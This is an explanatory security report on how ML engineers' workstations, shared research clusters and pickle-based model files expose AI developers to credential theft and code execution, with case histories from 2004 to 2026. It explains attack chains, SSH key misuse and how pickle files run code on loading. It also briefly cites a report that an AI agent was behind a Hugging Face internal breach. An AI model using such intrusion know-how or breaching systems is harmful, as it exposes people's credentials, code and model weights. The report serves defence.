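# How machine-learning engineers' working habits expose them to intrusion

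## What an ML engineer's machine runs and what it can reach

Machine-learning (ML) engineers write and run the programs that train AI models. Much of the software they use comes from other people, including packages from public collections, code released alongside research papers, and trained models uploaded by strangers. Engineers download it to their workstations, the laptops or desktops where they write code and log in to other systems. At a company that builds AI models, those systems include the training infrastructure, which consists of servers with graphics processors (GPUs), storage, and the code pipelines that turn data into a model. They may also hold the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. An intruder who can run code on an engineer's workstation can reach all of these more easily.

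In a developer-targeted intrusion, the attacker tries to run code on a software developer's machine, or to steal the developer's logins, because of what that developer can reach. *The serpents tongue luring the python out of its den*, from the security firm Cisco Talos, contrasts this with ordinary phishing, which may target a whole region or language group. Poisoned software packages reach developers, who often hold administrative rights over their company's source code, cloud accounts and the automated pipelines that build and release its products.

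### Code runs as the person who started it

Laptop operating systems tie permissions to user accounts. A program that a researcher starts can normally open any file she can open and connect to any address she can connect to. For example, a script she runs to resize images can also read the GPU cluster keys she keeps on her laptop. Python adds no barrier. According to NoComplexity, which publishes guidance on Python security, an attacker who gets code to run in Python inherits the full privileges of the process, which are usually those of the user. Phones, by contrast, give each app its own storage and require permission for it to look elsewhere.

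There are limits. Without an administrator's password, such code cannot read other users' files or rewrite the operating system. That is little comfort to an ML engineer, whose most useful secrets sit in her own home folder:

- SSH keys. SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote machine. The private half of a key pair stays on the laptop, the public half goes on the server, and whoever holds the private half can log in as its owner.
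- Cloud configuration files, in which the command-line tools of Amazon, Google and others save keys or login tokens.
- Environment variables, named values that a program passes on to whatever programs it starts. Engineers often put access tokens in them for convenience.
- Model-hub tokens, which let a program download private models, and sometimes upload new ones, under the engineer's name.
- Browser sessions. After a login the browser keeps a session token, proof that the login took place, and a thief who copies it may get in without the password or the second factor.

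Some of these have extra protection. A passphrase can encrypt an SSH key on disk, and browsers encrypt stored session data. But the protection is weakest while the engineer is working, because a program called an SSH agent commonly keeps the unlocked key in memory and, by default, lets any program running under her account log in with it. A hardware key that requires a touch for every login is harder to abuse because the secret never leaves the device.

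### A researcher's day

Hanna, an invented researcher at an AI company, wants to try a method from a new paper and begins by creating a Python environment. Two projects may need different versions of the same library, and a single Python installation cannot satisfy both. Python's *Virtual Environments and Packages* describes the solution, a virtual environment, which is a self-contained folder with its own Python and its own packages. Conda, a package manager common in scientific computing, creates similar environments and can also install non-Python software, such as GPU libraries.

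This separation only keeps packages organized, though people sometimes take it for a security measure. *PEP 405* (Meyer, 2011), the proposal that brought virtual environments into Python itself, describes the simplest one as a copy of the Python program (or a link to it), a short configuration file and a folder for packages. "Activating" the environment mainly puts its folder at the front of the list of places where the command line looks for programs. None of this changes what a program may read. A package inside a virtual environment can still read Hanna's SSH folder, pick up her environment variables and credentials, and connect to any address on the internet, according to the project page of *h5i senv*, a tool that adds a sandbox underneath. That page advertises a remedy, but its description is right, and the Talos analysts also note that a virtual environment shares the machine's file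 system and network.

The misunderstanding once led to an official vulnerability number. BakedPotato999 (2018), in *virtualenv Sandbox escape*, told the maintainers of virtualenv, a popular tool for making these environments, that a user could "escape" from one by starting an ordinary command shell. Other programmers replied that there was nothing to escape from. One wrote that the tool was "neither designed to nor does it provide any protection against malicious code". The project closed the report as invalid, and MITRE, which runs the catalogue of vulnerabilities, eventually marked the entry as disputed. Before it did, a user complained that an automatic filter had quarantined virtualenv because of the entry. Deleting an environment removes the packages in it but doesn't undo the theft of a key that one of them has already copied.

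Hanna next installs packages. When she types a package's name, pip, Python's standard installer, fetches it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the default registry, along with its dependencies, the other packages it needs. Often the paper's code includes a requirements file, a list of packages that pip installs in one go, so she does not even type the names. She may recognise a handful of the packages. Some come ready-built, but others arrive as source code that pip must build on her laptop. Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* demonstrates that a source package anywhere in the tree of dependencies can run its own code during that build. In *Addressing dependency version confusion exploit chain*, a thread on Python's own discussion forum, one participant objected to the idea that pip should prevent this, since it "by design downloads and runs arbitrary code from the internet".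 He defended the design, arguing that Python's packaging system exists to make sharing code easy, and he hoped that sharing would take priority if it ever conflicted with security.

Then she clones the paper's repository, copying its files with the version-control program Git. Cloning ordinarily runs none of the copied code. The risk comes when she follows the instructions and runs the setup script, or when she opens the folder in an editor such as Visual Studio Code and confirms that she trusts whoever wrote the files. The editor may then run tasks that the repository defines.

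The repository includes a notebook, a document that mixes text, charts and runnable blocks of code called cells. Jupyter, the project behind the most common notebook software, has a policy that opening someone else's notebook should not by itself run any code. Once Hanna runs a cell, though, its code runs with all her permissions. Anyone who can reach the server behind the notebook and log in can also run code on it, so Jupyter requires an access token by default. All logged-in users have the same powers by default, so a colleague to whom Hanna gives her token can do anything on the server that she can.

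After lunch she loads a checkpoint, a file of trained weights, from Hugging Face, the largest public store of models. If the file uses pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, it can call functions chosen by whoever made it while it loads. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle models in March 2025. Most such files are harmless, but researchers have found malicious ones on the site that steal credentials or open a remote connection for the attacker.

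Hanna's laptop is too small for the real experiment, so she logs in to a GPU server over SSH. Her home folder there often holds copies of the same tokens, because the server also needs to download models and read data. Anyone with administrator rights on the server can read those copies. She then submits the experiment to a scheduler such as Slurm or Kubernetes, which assigns jobs to the machines in a cluster. Slurm normally runs the job under her own account, while Kubernetes runs it under whatever identity the administrators have attached to it, which may have more or fewer rights than she does. Either way, the packages she chose in the morning usually run again on the cluster, alongside the company's training data.

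The job reads that data from object storage, a cloud service that keeps files as named objects in containers called buckets. Amazon S3 is the best-known example. Anyone with a valid key can fetch the files over the network. The service checks the key and its access rights, so a request from a poisoned package inside the job looks the same as one from Hanna's own script.

In the table, "laptop secrets" stands for the five kinds listed earlier: SSH keys, cloud configuration files, environment variables, model-hub tokens and browser sessions.

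| Step | Whose code runs | With whose permissions | What it can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create an environment | Python's or conda's own tools | Hanna's, on the laptop | All laptop secrets, though the code comes from a supplier she already relies on |
| Install packages | Build code from the authors of any source package, dependencies included | Hanna's, on the laptop | All laptop secrets |
| Clone a repository | Git alone, until she runs a script or trusts the folder in her editor; then the repository's authors' | Hanna's, on the laptop | All laptop secrets |
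| Open a notebook | None of the notebook's code on opening, by design; the notebook author's once she runs a cell | Those of the account that runs the notebook server | The secrets on that machine, plus any data the session has loaded |
| Load a checkpoint | With pickle, possibly code from whoever made the file | Those of the program that loads it | The secrets on whichever machine loads it |
| Log in to a GPU server | The server's software and her own start-up scripts | Hanna's account on the server | Her files and tokens there, and any shared folders open to her |
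| Submit a job | Her training code and every package it uses | Hanna's account, or an identity attached to the job | Variables and keys passed to the job, training data, saved checkpoints |
| Read from cloud storage | Whatever program holds the key | Those the cloud account grants to that key | Every bucket the key opens |

Hanna made one decision at each step. Most felt like reading or copying, but several let a stranger's code run with her full access.

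### From a fake interview to the employer's systems

North Korean operators have used fake job interviews to infect developers' computers. According to Microsoft's *Contagious Interview malware delivered through fake developer job interviews* (2026), the campaign has run since at least December 2022. The attackers pose as recruiters from cryptocurrency traders or AI companies and take developers through a convincing hiring process that includes a coding test. The test contains a malicious package for npm, the JavaScript counterpart of pip, or a Visual Studio Code project whose tasks start once the candidate agrees to trust its author. A backdoor then searches the disk for private keys, password-manager files and files of environment settings. In mid-September 2026, seven agencies from the United States, Japan, Australia and Germany publicly tied the campaign to a North Korean group they call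 WaterPlum. Computer Crime Research Center's *Joint Advisory Ties North Korean 'WaterPlum' Group to 30,000 Infected Devices* adds that the group had used AI face-swapping tools in video interviews. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Attackers Hit 30,000 Devices and Steal $10.7m*, the agencies counted at least 30,000 infected devices in more than 100 countries between about December 2025 and July 2026, and $10.7 million in cryptocurrency sent to North Korea. The main victims were web designers, engineers and cryptocurrency specialists, so it is clearer that the attackers impersonated AI companies than that they targeted those companies' staff. The totals also don't show how many employers the group entered through a candidate's laptop. However, a candidate may carry the infected computer into the next job months after the interview, as Tom's Hardware's *North Korea used job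 interviews to deploy malware on 30,000 devices* points out.

Developer-targeted intrusions tend to follow the same chain, whether they start with a recruiter or a mistyped package name. For Hanna it would go like this:

1. Foothold. The attacker's code runs on a first machine or account, here her laptop, by way of a package she installs.
2. Stolen credentials. The code copies her SSH key, her storage key and her browser's session tokens, and sends them out.
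3. Lateral movement. The attacker uses them to get into other machines and accounts in the company, such as the GPU server.
4. Target. The attacker reaches something worth having.
5. Data leaving. The attacker copies it out of the company's network.

In practice, intruders skip steps. A storage key copied from the laptop may open a bucket of checkpoints directly, without access to the GPU server. Attackers also have the advantage of speed in the early stages. The Talos analysts say that public registries remove malicious packages within hours, but that the payload can run within minutes of installation and the stolen data can be gone within an hour. Removing the package prevents new victims, but the keys already stolen remain a risk until earlier victims replace them.

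Microsoft advises employers to have staff run an interviewer's test in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer with no company credentials on it, so that an intruder who gets in finds little to steal. It also recommends short-lived credentials, so that any the code does steal expire sooner, and a second login factor for source control and cloud consoles. The second factor helps against stolen passwords but much less against a stolen session token, since the token is evidence that the user has already given the second factor.

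According to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026), an intruder copied about 170 of the security company CrowdSec's private code repositories using a GitHub token linked to an attack on the TanStack packages on npm. The token belonged to a former employee's account. TechTarget's *CrowdSec breach exposes security blind spots in developer access* (2026) concludes that disabling a departing employee's corporate login is not enough, because tokens issued for development work can keep working afterward.

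CrowdSec's intruder took code. At an AI developer, code can be worth more than the product built on it, because it holds algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. A repository is also small, and copying one looks much like an engineer's normal work. Another possible target is compute, or GPU time. An intruder who wants to run their own jobs on a cluster does not need to get a large file out. A third is a model's weights. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, and larger models run to terabytes. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so a company may protect its weights with controls that Hanna's ordinary credentials do not satisfy.

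## Stolen logins on shared research computers, 2004 to 2020

Universities ran shared machines like Hanna's GPU server for decades before anyone trained large neural networks on them. A supercomputer is many computers joined by a fast network. Its users log in over SSH to one of a few login nodes, prepare their work there and submit it to a scheduler. Hundreds or thousands of people share those login nodes, many of whom work for other institutions. AI clusters are set up the same way. Containers and web dashboards later gave intruders other ways in, but by 2004 a stolen login was already enough to get from one shared machine to the next.

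### The Stakkato intrusions

In the winter of 2003–04, security staff at the San Diego Supercomputer Center began hearing about break-ins at other research sites. The intruder had gained root, the administrator's account on Linux and similar systems, at those sites. He had then replaced the SSH client, the program people use to log in from one machine to another, with a copy that also recorded the passwords they typed. Singer's *tempting fate* is an unusually frank account of what happened when one of those passwords belonged to a San Diego user.

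In late March 2004 an automatic email reported that a system administrator had failed to run a command as root. Staff phoned the administrator, who had not tried to run it. The logs showed a user logging in from a partner institution and, within a minute, again from a cable modem in the Pacific Northwest. The intruder immediately logged in to every other machine where that user had an account. The intruder then got root, probably through a flaw that staff had already patched. The patch was not yet active because nobody had restarted the machine since installing it.

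The intruder gained root access to eight machines out of several hundred. After a newspaper quoted a spokesperson as saying that he had not reached the center's infrastructure, he took over a supercomputer's login node, sent its users the quote and shut the node down. Staff changed several thousand passwords. Then someone at another university found a copy of Singer's own inbox, which included messages newer than the clean-up. The flaw was in the file server that held users' home directories. Because of one missing setting, an ordinary user could impersonate anyone except root and read and change their files, including the lists of keys allowed to log in. Before Singer's team fixed the flaw, the intruder erased a couple of home directories and the center disconnected itself from the internet.

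A similar intrusion hit Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre in June 2004. On 16 June, *Security breach* (Nixon, 2004) told users that someone had stolen passwords from people logging in from compromised computers at Chalmers, another Swedish university. The centre disabled every account and sent out new passwords by paper mail. On 22 June the intruder got in again, apparently with one of the new passwords. According to *Yet another intrusion* (Nixon, 2004), the centre then cut itself off from all other networks while staff examined every machine. It also asked users to check their own SSH clients, which could steal new passwords if they had been tampered with.

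The number of sites the intruder entered is uncertain. The National Supercomputer Centre's *NSC News* (2006) reported hundreds, including CERN, MIT, Stanford and US military installations, while *Our Current Threat Environment* (Nixon, 2013) gave more than 1,000 over 18 months. Neither source lists all the sites it counted. A court convicted a 16-year-old of six intrusions and gave him a suspended sentence. In 2009 US prosecutors indicted a Swedish man, known online as "Stakkato", for allegedly intruding at NASA and stealing source code from the network company Cisco (U.S. Department of Justice, *Swedish National Charged with Hacking and Theft of Trade Secrets*). Sweden agreed in 2010 to take over the prosecution.

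### How one login becomes many

SSH encrypts traffic between two machines, but that gives little protection when an intruder controls one of them. If a user logs in to server A and from there to server B, an SSH client modified by the intruder on A captures B's name, the username and the password.

Logging in with a key avoids typing that password. But users who want to continue from A to B often store a private key on A, and anyone who can read the file can use the key if it has no passphrase. *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting* (Schechter, Jung and colleagues, 2005) reports that 61.7% of the 447 private keys found on 173 machines had no passphrase. The sample is old and self-selected, since users or administrators volunteered to run the script that collected the data, but the underlying problem remains. As Davenport points out in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026),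 the administrator of B sees only the public half of the key and can't tell whether the private half has a passphrase, or even which machine it is on.

An intruder with a stolen login also needs to know which servers it might open. SSH keeps a list of the servers each user has contacted, so that it can warn her if an impostor answers next time. Nearly half of the users in the 2005 study had at least one server on a distant network in their list. Following the lists from a typical machine led to more than a hundred others in two steps and thousands in three. An intruder could reach that many only if he could break into every server listed, but the lists leave him little searching to do. Schechter and colleagues proposed scrambling the stored names, and the developers of OpenSSH, the most widely used version of SSH, added that as an option in March 2005. More than twenty years later, Davenport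 still called the list, together with the user's SSH settings, "the answer to a villain's prayer".

Agent forwarding was meant to keep private keys off servers. When it is on, a program on server A can pass a login request from server B back to the user's laptop, where the SSH agent signs it with the unlocked key. The key never leaves the laptop, but an intruder who controls the user's account on A, or has root there, can also send requests to the agent while the user is connected. Most agents sign these requests without checking whether the user meant to approve them.

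Clusters commonly keep users' home directories on a shared file server, so that users find the same files whichever machine they log in to. The home directory normally also holds the list of public keys that can open the account. An intruder who adds a key to that list on one machine adds it on all of them, and the key keeps working after the user changes her password. For this reason, Singer's team had to check every user's list.

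An intruder could get far this way because researchers collaborate and have accounts in more than one place. Most of San Diego's several thousand users worked at other institutions. In Britain, according to Davenport, users start on their own university's machine and move on to the regional and national ones, and the heaviest users get accounts on as many as they can.

### A student's key, stolen on server A

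Suppose an intruder gets into a student's account on server A, a departmental machine, and copies a private key stored there without a passphrase. The student made that key to log in to server B, which holds the matching public key. He also has accounts on ten other departmental machines, where he has never set up a key, and on a supercomputer at a national centre. The supercomputer accepts only a second key, which he keeps on his laptop and also uses to log in to A.

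| Setup | Machines the intruder can enter | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Separate home directories, no agent forwarding | A and B | Only B recognizes the stolen key |
| Shared home directories, no agent forwarding | A, B and the ten other departmental machines | All twelve read the same list of accepted keys |
| Separate home directories, agent forwarding on | A, B and the national supercomputer | While the student is connected to A, the intruder can have his laptop's agent sign a login to the supercomputer |

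With both habits in place, the intruder can get into all thirteen machines. A passphrase on the stolen key would have protected B in the first case, at least until the student typed it into a doctored client. It would not have helped with shared home directories, because an intruder already inside the student's account on A can add their own key to the list. With forwarding, the intruder loses access to the supercomputer when the student disconnects, unless they have already added a key there too.

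The table also covers only one student. If the intruder gets root on any of these machines, they can read every other user's unprotected keys there and record the passwords people type. Each of those users has their own set of machines they can log in to.

The student can also reach B without keeping a private key on A or forwarding an agent to it. Schechter and colleagues wrote an extension that lets the laptop connect through A with a separate connection encrypted all the way to B, so A only passes on traffic it can't read. OpenSSH later gained a similar feature called ProxyJump. Connecting this way removes the first and third routes in the table but leaves the shared list of keys as it was.

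### May 2020

The method hardly changed after 2005. In August 2011, *Compromised clusters used for bitcoin mining* (Nixon, 2011) described intruders who entered academic clusters with stolen SSH logins, gained root and installed altered SSH programs to collect more logins. Nixon was by then leading incident response for EGI, a federation of research computing sites. Two years later he said that 90% of incidents in his community came from stolen or weak SSH credentials. He gave no count to support the figure, though few people had seen more of these cases.

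On 11 May 2020 the University of Edinburgh closed logins to ARCHER, Britain's national research supercomputer, after an attack on its login nodes. Jobs already running or waiting continued, according to SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack Hits ARCHER Supercomputer in UK* (2020). Within days the Jülich Research Centre in Germany had shut down three systems and the technical university in Dresden one, according to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*. The Swiss national centre had also closed outside access by then. SiliconANGLE (2020) counted at least a dozen targeted machines across Europe. Infosecurity Magazine quoted EGI's security team's finding that an attacker was "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials". The stolen logins came from university networks in Poland and China, among other places. As of 20 May, EGI (2020) had no evidence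 that the intruders had reached its federation's data centres.

Davenport, a mathematician at the University of Bath, led the response on Balena, a much smaller machine with 400 users. On 12 May the university's security manager identified an account that gave the intruders a way onto it. Davenport authorized a temporary block on outgoing connections that evening, but by the next afternoon the team believed Balena was compromised and took it offline. An intruder had gained root access, and the team never learned how. They restored the machine with the latest updates and brought it back on 22 May, without knowing whether the updates had fixed the vulnerability. In June 2026 Davenport wrote that the method was still not public.

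Warnings did not spread reliably between sites. Cray, the manufacturer, heard of the trouble at Jülich through its German office, which told its British office, which told ARCHER's staff. The University of Bath's mail system classified the incident emails as spam.

### What the centres changed

The first step was to reset credentials. Edinburgh invalidated every ARCHER password and SSH key. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record that the operators of Isambard, a regional machine, had found no evidence of access but still scrambled passwords and forced key changes. Bath made recent users of Balena change their main university passwords. The usual practice would have been to reset all 25,000 university accounts, but Davenport decided against it because online exams were starting on 18 May, at the height of the pandemic.

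Second factors took longer to reach ordinary users. After 2004 San Diego gave login tokens only to the administrators of its critical machines. Singer thought that tokens for everyone would cost too much, mainly because of the support they would need. After the 2020 attacks, ARCHER began to require a key together with a typed secret, and Queen Mary University of London (QMUL) began to ask for both a password and a key. This stops a thief who has only one of the two. But if a user keeps her private key on a doctored server and types her password there, the thief can collect both, so QMUL's other instruction, that private keys stay on the workstation, matters at least as much. (A thief may of course rob the workstation instead, which became a common route later.)

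Centres also reconsidered their login nodes. Bath had blocked outgoing connections as an emergency measure, but a permanent block would be awkward for researchers who move data between centres. Its Balena system had been hard to patch because a job could run for a week and clearing the machine of jobs could take longer, so staff updated it about once a year. For its next system, Bath bought two sets of login nodes so that staff could update one while people used the other. Singer argued that a firewall would not have protected San Diego, because it would have had to allow SSH connections for users, and the intruder also came in over SSH.

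Most of the evidence that researchers resisted security measures comes from administrators. When someone at Isambard suggested disabling all SSH keys, Davenport expected "significant user friction". People use keys because typing a password every time they copy data or submit a job is tedious, and an unattended script can't type one. In a 2008 mailing-list thread called *Security issues*, Nixon complained that users would "forever be borrowing each other's accounts", which makes a breach hard to contain. Still, on the day Bath announced its forced password change, Davenport dealt with only one troubled user. Perhaps people put up with more in an emergency than they normally would.

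### What the intruders wanted

The San Diego intruder sent insulting messages to every address he could find, which suggests he wanted attention. A wish for attention doesn't explain the theft of Cisco's source code, and the Justice Department's announcement gave no motive. Money was a clearer motive in 2011, when intruders used the clusters to mine bitcoin.

The motives for the 2020 attacks are not fully clear. Some of the machines mined Monero, a cryptocurrency. Infosecurity Magazine attributed both incidents in EGI's analysis to mining, but Duo, a security company, distinguished a second group of attacks that only installed a backdoor. Davenport suspects that the mining was camouflage. Vumetric's *Danger zone! Brit research supercomputer ARCHER hit with SSH-nixing cyber attack* (2020) reports speculation that a hostile state wanted coronavirus research, but nobody has published evidence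 for it. At Bath, investigators found signs of preparation but could not tell whether the intruder had taken anything.

In February 2021 the security company ESET (2021) published an analysis of Kobalos, a backdoor that works only for someone who has both a particular private key and a long password. Working with CERN's security team, ESET had found it on supercomputers, at a large Asian internet provider and at a North American security vendor. The operators had also replaced the SSH client on infected machines with one that recorded usernames, passwords and destinations, as Threatpost reported. ESET did not know how the operators had first gained administrator access, but it thought a known flaw more likely than a secret one because some of the machines ran outdated software. It described the mining incidents of 2020 as "perhaps unrelated", according to Help Net Security's *Linux malware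 backdoors supercomputers*. Kobalos could run any command its operators chose, so its code did not reveal their purpose, and stealing logins seemed a small aim for such sophisticated malware, as TechRadar's *This devious Linux malware is targeting supercomputers* noted.

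## Model files that run code when loaded, 2011 to 2026

Unlike the intruders on university clusters, an attacker who publishes a model file may not need a stolen login, because the researcher who loads the file runs the attacker's code. Programmers knew about this danger in Python's pickle format long before machine learning adopted it, and pickle files are still common on Hugging Face.

### How a pickle file runs code

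A pickle file stores numbers and text directly. For more complicated objects, it stores the name of a function and the arguments to call it with, and Python calls that function during loading to rebuild the object. Programmers can choose the function for their own types of object.

A pickle file is therefore a list of instructions, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out in order. The interpreter keeps its working material on a stack, a pile where the last item added comes off first. As Kellas and colleagues explain, some instructions create simple values, GLOBAL imports a function by name, and REDUCE calls it. This harmless file prints one line:

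| Instruction | What Python does | What is on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL "builtins print" | Imports the ordinary `print` function | `print` |
| BINUNICODE "Hello from the file" | Adds a piece of text | `print`, then the text |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a set of arguments | `print`, then the arguments |
| REDUCE | Calls `print` with those arguments and keeps the result | `None`, Python's value for "nothing" |
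| STOP | Ends the program and returns the top item | Empty |

The program that loaded this file gets back `None` instead of a model, but by then the line is already on the screen. The format doesn't limit GLOBAL to functions related to models. An attacker can also insert a function call into a working model's file, and the model still loads normally, so the victim has no reason to suspect anything.

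Python can't block all imports and function calls when it loads a model file, because genuine checkpoints need both to rebuild their weights. The number they need varies a lot between libraries. Kellas and colleagues examined 76 models made with sentence-transformers, a text-processing library, and found only five different imports and two different calls among them. Models from the image-recognition library YOLOv11 used 63 imports and 11 calls.

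### From web servers to checkpoints

The risk was public by July 2002, when Epler posted *Exploit for a security hole in the pickle module for Python versions* (2002), an attack on Python versions up to 2.1. Python's manual later carried a prominent warning: "Never unpickle data received from an untrusted or unauthenticated source." In March 2011, a programmer quoted it in the blog post *Exploiting misuse of Python's "pickle"* (Made of Bugs, 2011). He had just come across a project that accepted pickles from strangers over a network, and few of the friends he asked knew how easily someone could exploit that.

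*Sour Pickles* (Slaviero, 2011), presented later that year at the Black Hat security conference, was the first proper manual for attackers and testers. Slaviero wrote that pickle was well known to be able to run arbitrary functions, but that the published attacks were simple examples. He surveyed public Python code for vulnerable programs and wrote tools for building more capable attack files. Models were not yet the concern. A speaker who returned to the subject eleven years later, in a talk hosted online by the German library TIB, recalled that the 2011 attacks were mostly against web servers. Some servers stored a pickle in the visitor's browser as a cookie, and an attacker could send back a malicious one.

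PyTorch, a leading library for building neural networks, made pickle its official model format in 2018, according to Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*. They attribute the choice to convenience, since pickle is compact and can restore a complex object together with its methods, the functions that belong to it. Sangaline (2017), in *Dangerous Pickles*, a warning about the format, also praised it for handling nearly anything a programmer gives it. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found pickle or a close relative among the recommended options for scikit-learn, a library for simpler statistical models. The developers of XGBoost, another such library, recommend pickle for distributed training because their own format leaves out some training settings.

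Loading files that could run code was not reckless while researchers mostly reloaded checkpoints they had saved themselves. But colleagues now share checkpoints, which reportedly played a part in the sabotage of training runs at ByteDance, and millions of people download them from strangers on Hugging Face. Python's documentation had already warned against unpickling data from untrusted sources.

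### Malicious models on Hugging Face

In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful payloads, after excluding false alarms. About 95% of the models JFrog flagged were PyTorch files, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* focuses on one PyTorch file, uploaded by a user called baller423. Loading the file opened a reverse shell, an outgoing connection that lets someone at the other end run commands on the victim's machine.

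The number of real attacks among them is uncertain. JFrog wrote that most "malicious" payloads came from researchers or bug-bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. One payload opened the calculator on a Mac. The baller423 file connected to an address on a South Korean research network, and the page for a near-identical model told visitors not to download it. JFrog then let the attacker's server connect to a decoy machine full of fake credentials. Nobody typed a command, and the connection ended after a day. This suggests that a researcher was behind the file. However, users reported another model, apparently from the same group, as dangerous, and JFrog believed those users were victims. Whatever the operator intended, a working reverse shell would have given him Hanna's keys.

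ReversingLabs, another security company, found two more in February 2025. They too contained a reverse shell, and Hugging Face's scanners had not marked them as unsafe. ReversingLabs thought the files looked more like a test of a new technique than a campaign, because they did not imitate any popular model. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours, according to CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of software supply-chain attacks. The pickles were deliberately broken, but loading one still ran the payload, because Python carries out the instructions as it reads them and the payload came before the damage. The maintainers of Picklescan, the scanner involved, later improved its handling of broken files.

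Larger searches also found few malicious models. Digregorio and colleagues cite a project that monitored Hugging Face for three months and found 91. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that this project scanned about 760,000 models, a rate of roughly one in 8,000, and that a different team found 14 among 12,793, or about one in 900. The two teams chose their models and detected malice differently, so neither rate is a good estimate for the whole site. By April 2025 the company Protect AI had recorded 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, but these are scanner warnings, and such scanners often flag features that harmless models use.

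The evidence shows that attacks through model files work and that many people have tried them, but there are very few confirmed victims. Hugging Face itself is also a target, though the company said after the July 2026 intrusion that it had seen no sign of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

### Safetensors and how many people use it

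Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file contains arrays of weights and their names, types and shapes. It has no instructions for importing or calling anything, so a program can load the weights without running code from the file. Independent auditors have reviewed the format, and Kellas and colleagues consider it secure.

That security comes from leaving code out of the file. The weights are useless without code that describes the network, so the user has to get it somewhere else. Often it comes from a well-known library, but some repositories ship their own Python code beside the weights, and using safetensors does not make that code safe. Old checkpoints also need converting, and the converter has to read the pickle first. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that the security startup HiddenLayer demonstrated an attack on safetensors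 that started from a malicious PyTorch model.

Safetensors has nearly solved the problem for the best-known language models. Meta released Llama 4 in the format, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3 and DeepSeek with R1. But pickle was still common across Hugging Face in March 2025, when 44.9% of popular repositories contained it. That figure comes from the last of ten measurements that Kellas and colleagues began in January 2023, which covered 16,661 repositories. At least a fifth of those offered only pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

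Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models came to about 2.1 billion and were still rising, but that number overstates the exposure. About 1.7 billion of those downloads went to repositories that also held safetensors files, which Hugging Face's own Transformers library normally picks when it has a choice. The 400 million or more downloads of pickle-only repositories are a better measure of how often people had no safe option. Many of these downloads were automatic, though, and the count doesn't measure how many people loaded the files or what precautions they took. The figures are also a year and a half old.

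Some models also come with pickle files that hold something other than weights. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose publishers had added a pickle file recording the training settings. Someone could choose a model because its weights were in safetensors and then open the pickle file out of curiosity.

### Formats advertised as safe

Two other projects tried to save more of the model than safetensors does while avoiding pickle. Keras, a library for building neural networks, describes the network's layers in JSON, a plain-text data format, and has a "safe mode" that is on by default. Skops, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022 for scikit-learn models, also uses JSON and relies on the user to approve any unfamiliar type of object.

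Digregorio and colleagues analyzed Keras and Skops by hand and found six previously unknown flaws, three in each, that let a model file run code of the attacker's choosing. In Keras, the JSON could name a function unrelated to neural networks, and the loader would import it. After the developers restricted imports to trusted modules, the researchers got around the restriction with Keras's own functions, one of which switched safe mode off. Keras also silently ignored the safe-mode setting for files in its older format. Two of the Skops flaws came from a mismatch between the names the user approved and the functions the loader used. The third was that Skops switched without warning to a pickle-based loader if a file was not in the Skops format.

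The developers have fixed all six flaws, but the flaws show why JSON is no protection in itself. If a JSON file can specify which function to call, it does the same job as the GLOBAL and REDUCE instructions, and safety depends on how carefully the loader checks the name. Safetensors files avoid this problem because they can't specify a function. In an exchange about one of the Keras problems the researchers had reported, Google's security team wrote, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code," and said it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary.

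Many engineers seem to trust the "safe" label more than Google does. The same researchers surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them that the study was about security. Participants read short scripts and rated how comfortable they would be running them, from 1 to 10. Turning on Keras's safe mode raised the average from 4.5 to 7.8, and the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. For PyTorch's equivalent, `weights_only`, comfort rose only from 5.9 to 7.0. The sample was small and recruited partly through social media, but respondents were more comfortable with PyTorch's unrestricted pickle loading than with Keras's safe mode switched off, although both could run arbitrary code. Calling a setting "safe" may at least help people notice when someone turns it off.

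### PyTorch's weights-only loading

PyTorch kept pickle but added a stricter way to load pickle files. With weights-only loading, introduced in 2022, the interpreter accepts only a short list of functions and types needed to rebuild weights and simple values. If the file contains a reference to anything else, loading stops with an error. The `print` example above would fail at its first instruction. Version 2.6 made weights-only loading the default, so users now have to turn it off to get the old behaviour.

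Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format and found that 219 of them, or 15.4%, contained a model that could not be loaded in PyTorch's weights-only mode. People downloaded those 219 repositories about 79.6 million times in a month. Most of the failures come from ordinary functions, in libraries such as NumPy, that are not on PyTorch's list of allowed functions. Users can extend the list, but a user who sees an unfamiliar name has little basis for deciding whether it is safe. Some library developers avoid the problem by disabling the check in their own code. The developers of flair, a language-processing library, did this, so anyone who loads a flair model in the recommended way gets unrestricted pickle loading without having chosen it.

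In April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a crafted file run code even with weights-only loading on. It affected versions up to 2.5.1 and was fixed in 2.6. Engineers who had turned on the option in an older version were therefore less protected than they thought. ML projects often stay on old versions to keep results reproducible. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras releases from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones, even after critical security fixes. They consider this suggestive, not proof, but it fits the habit of installing whatever versions a paper's requirements file lists.

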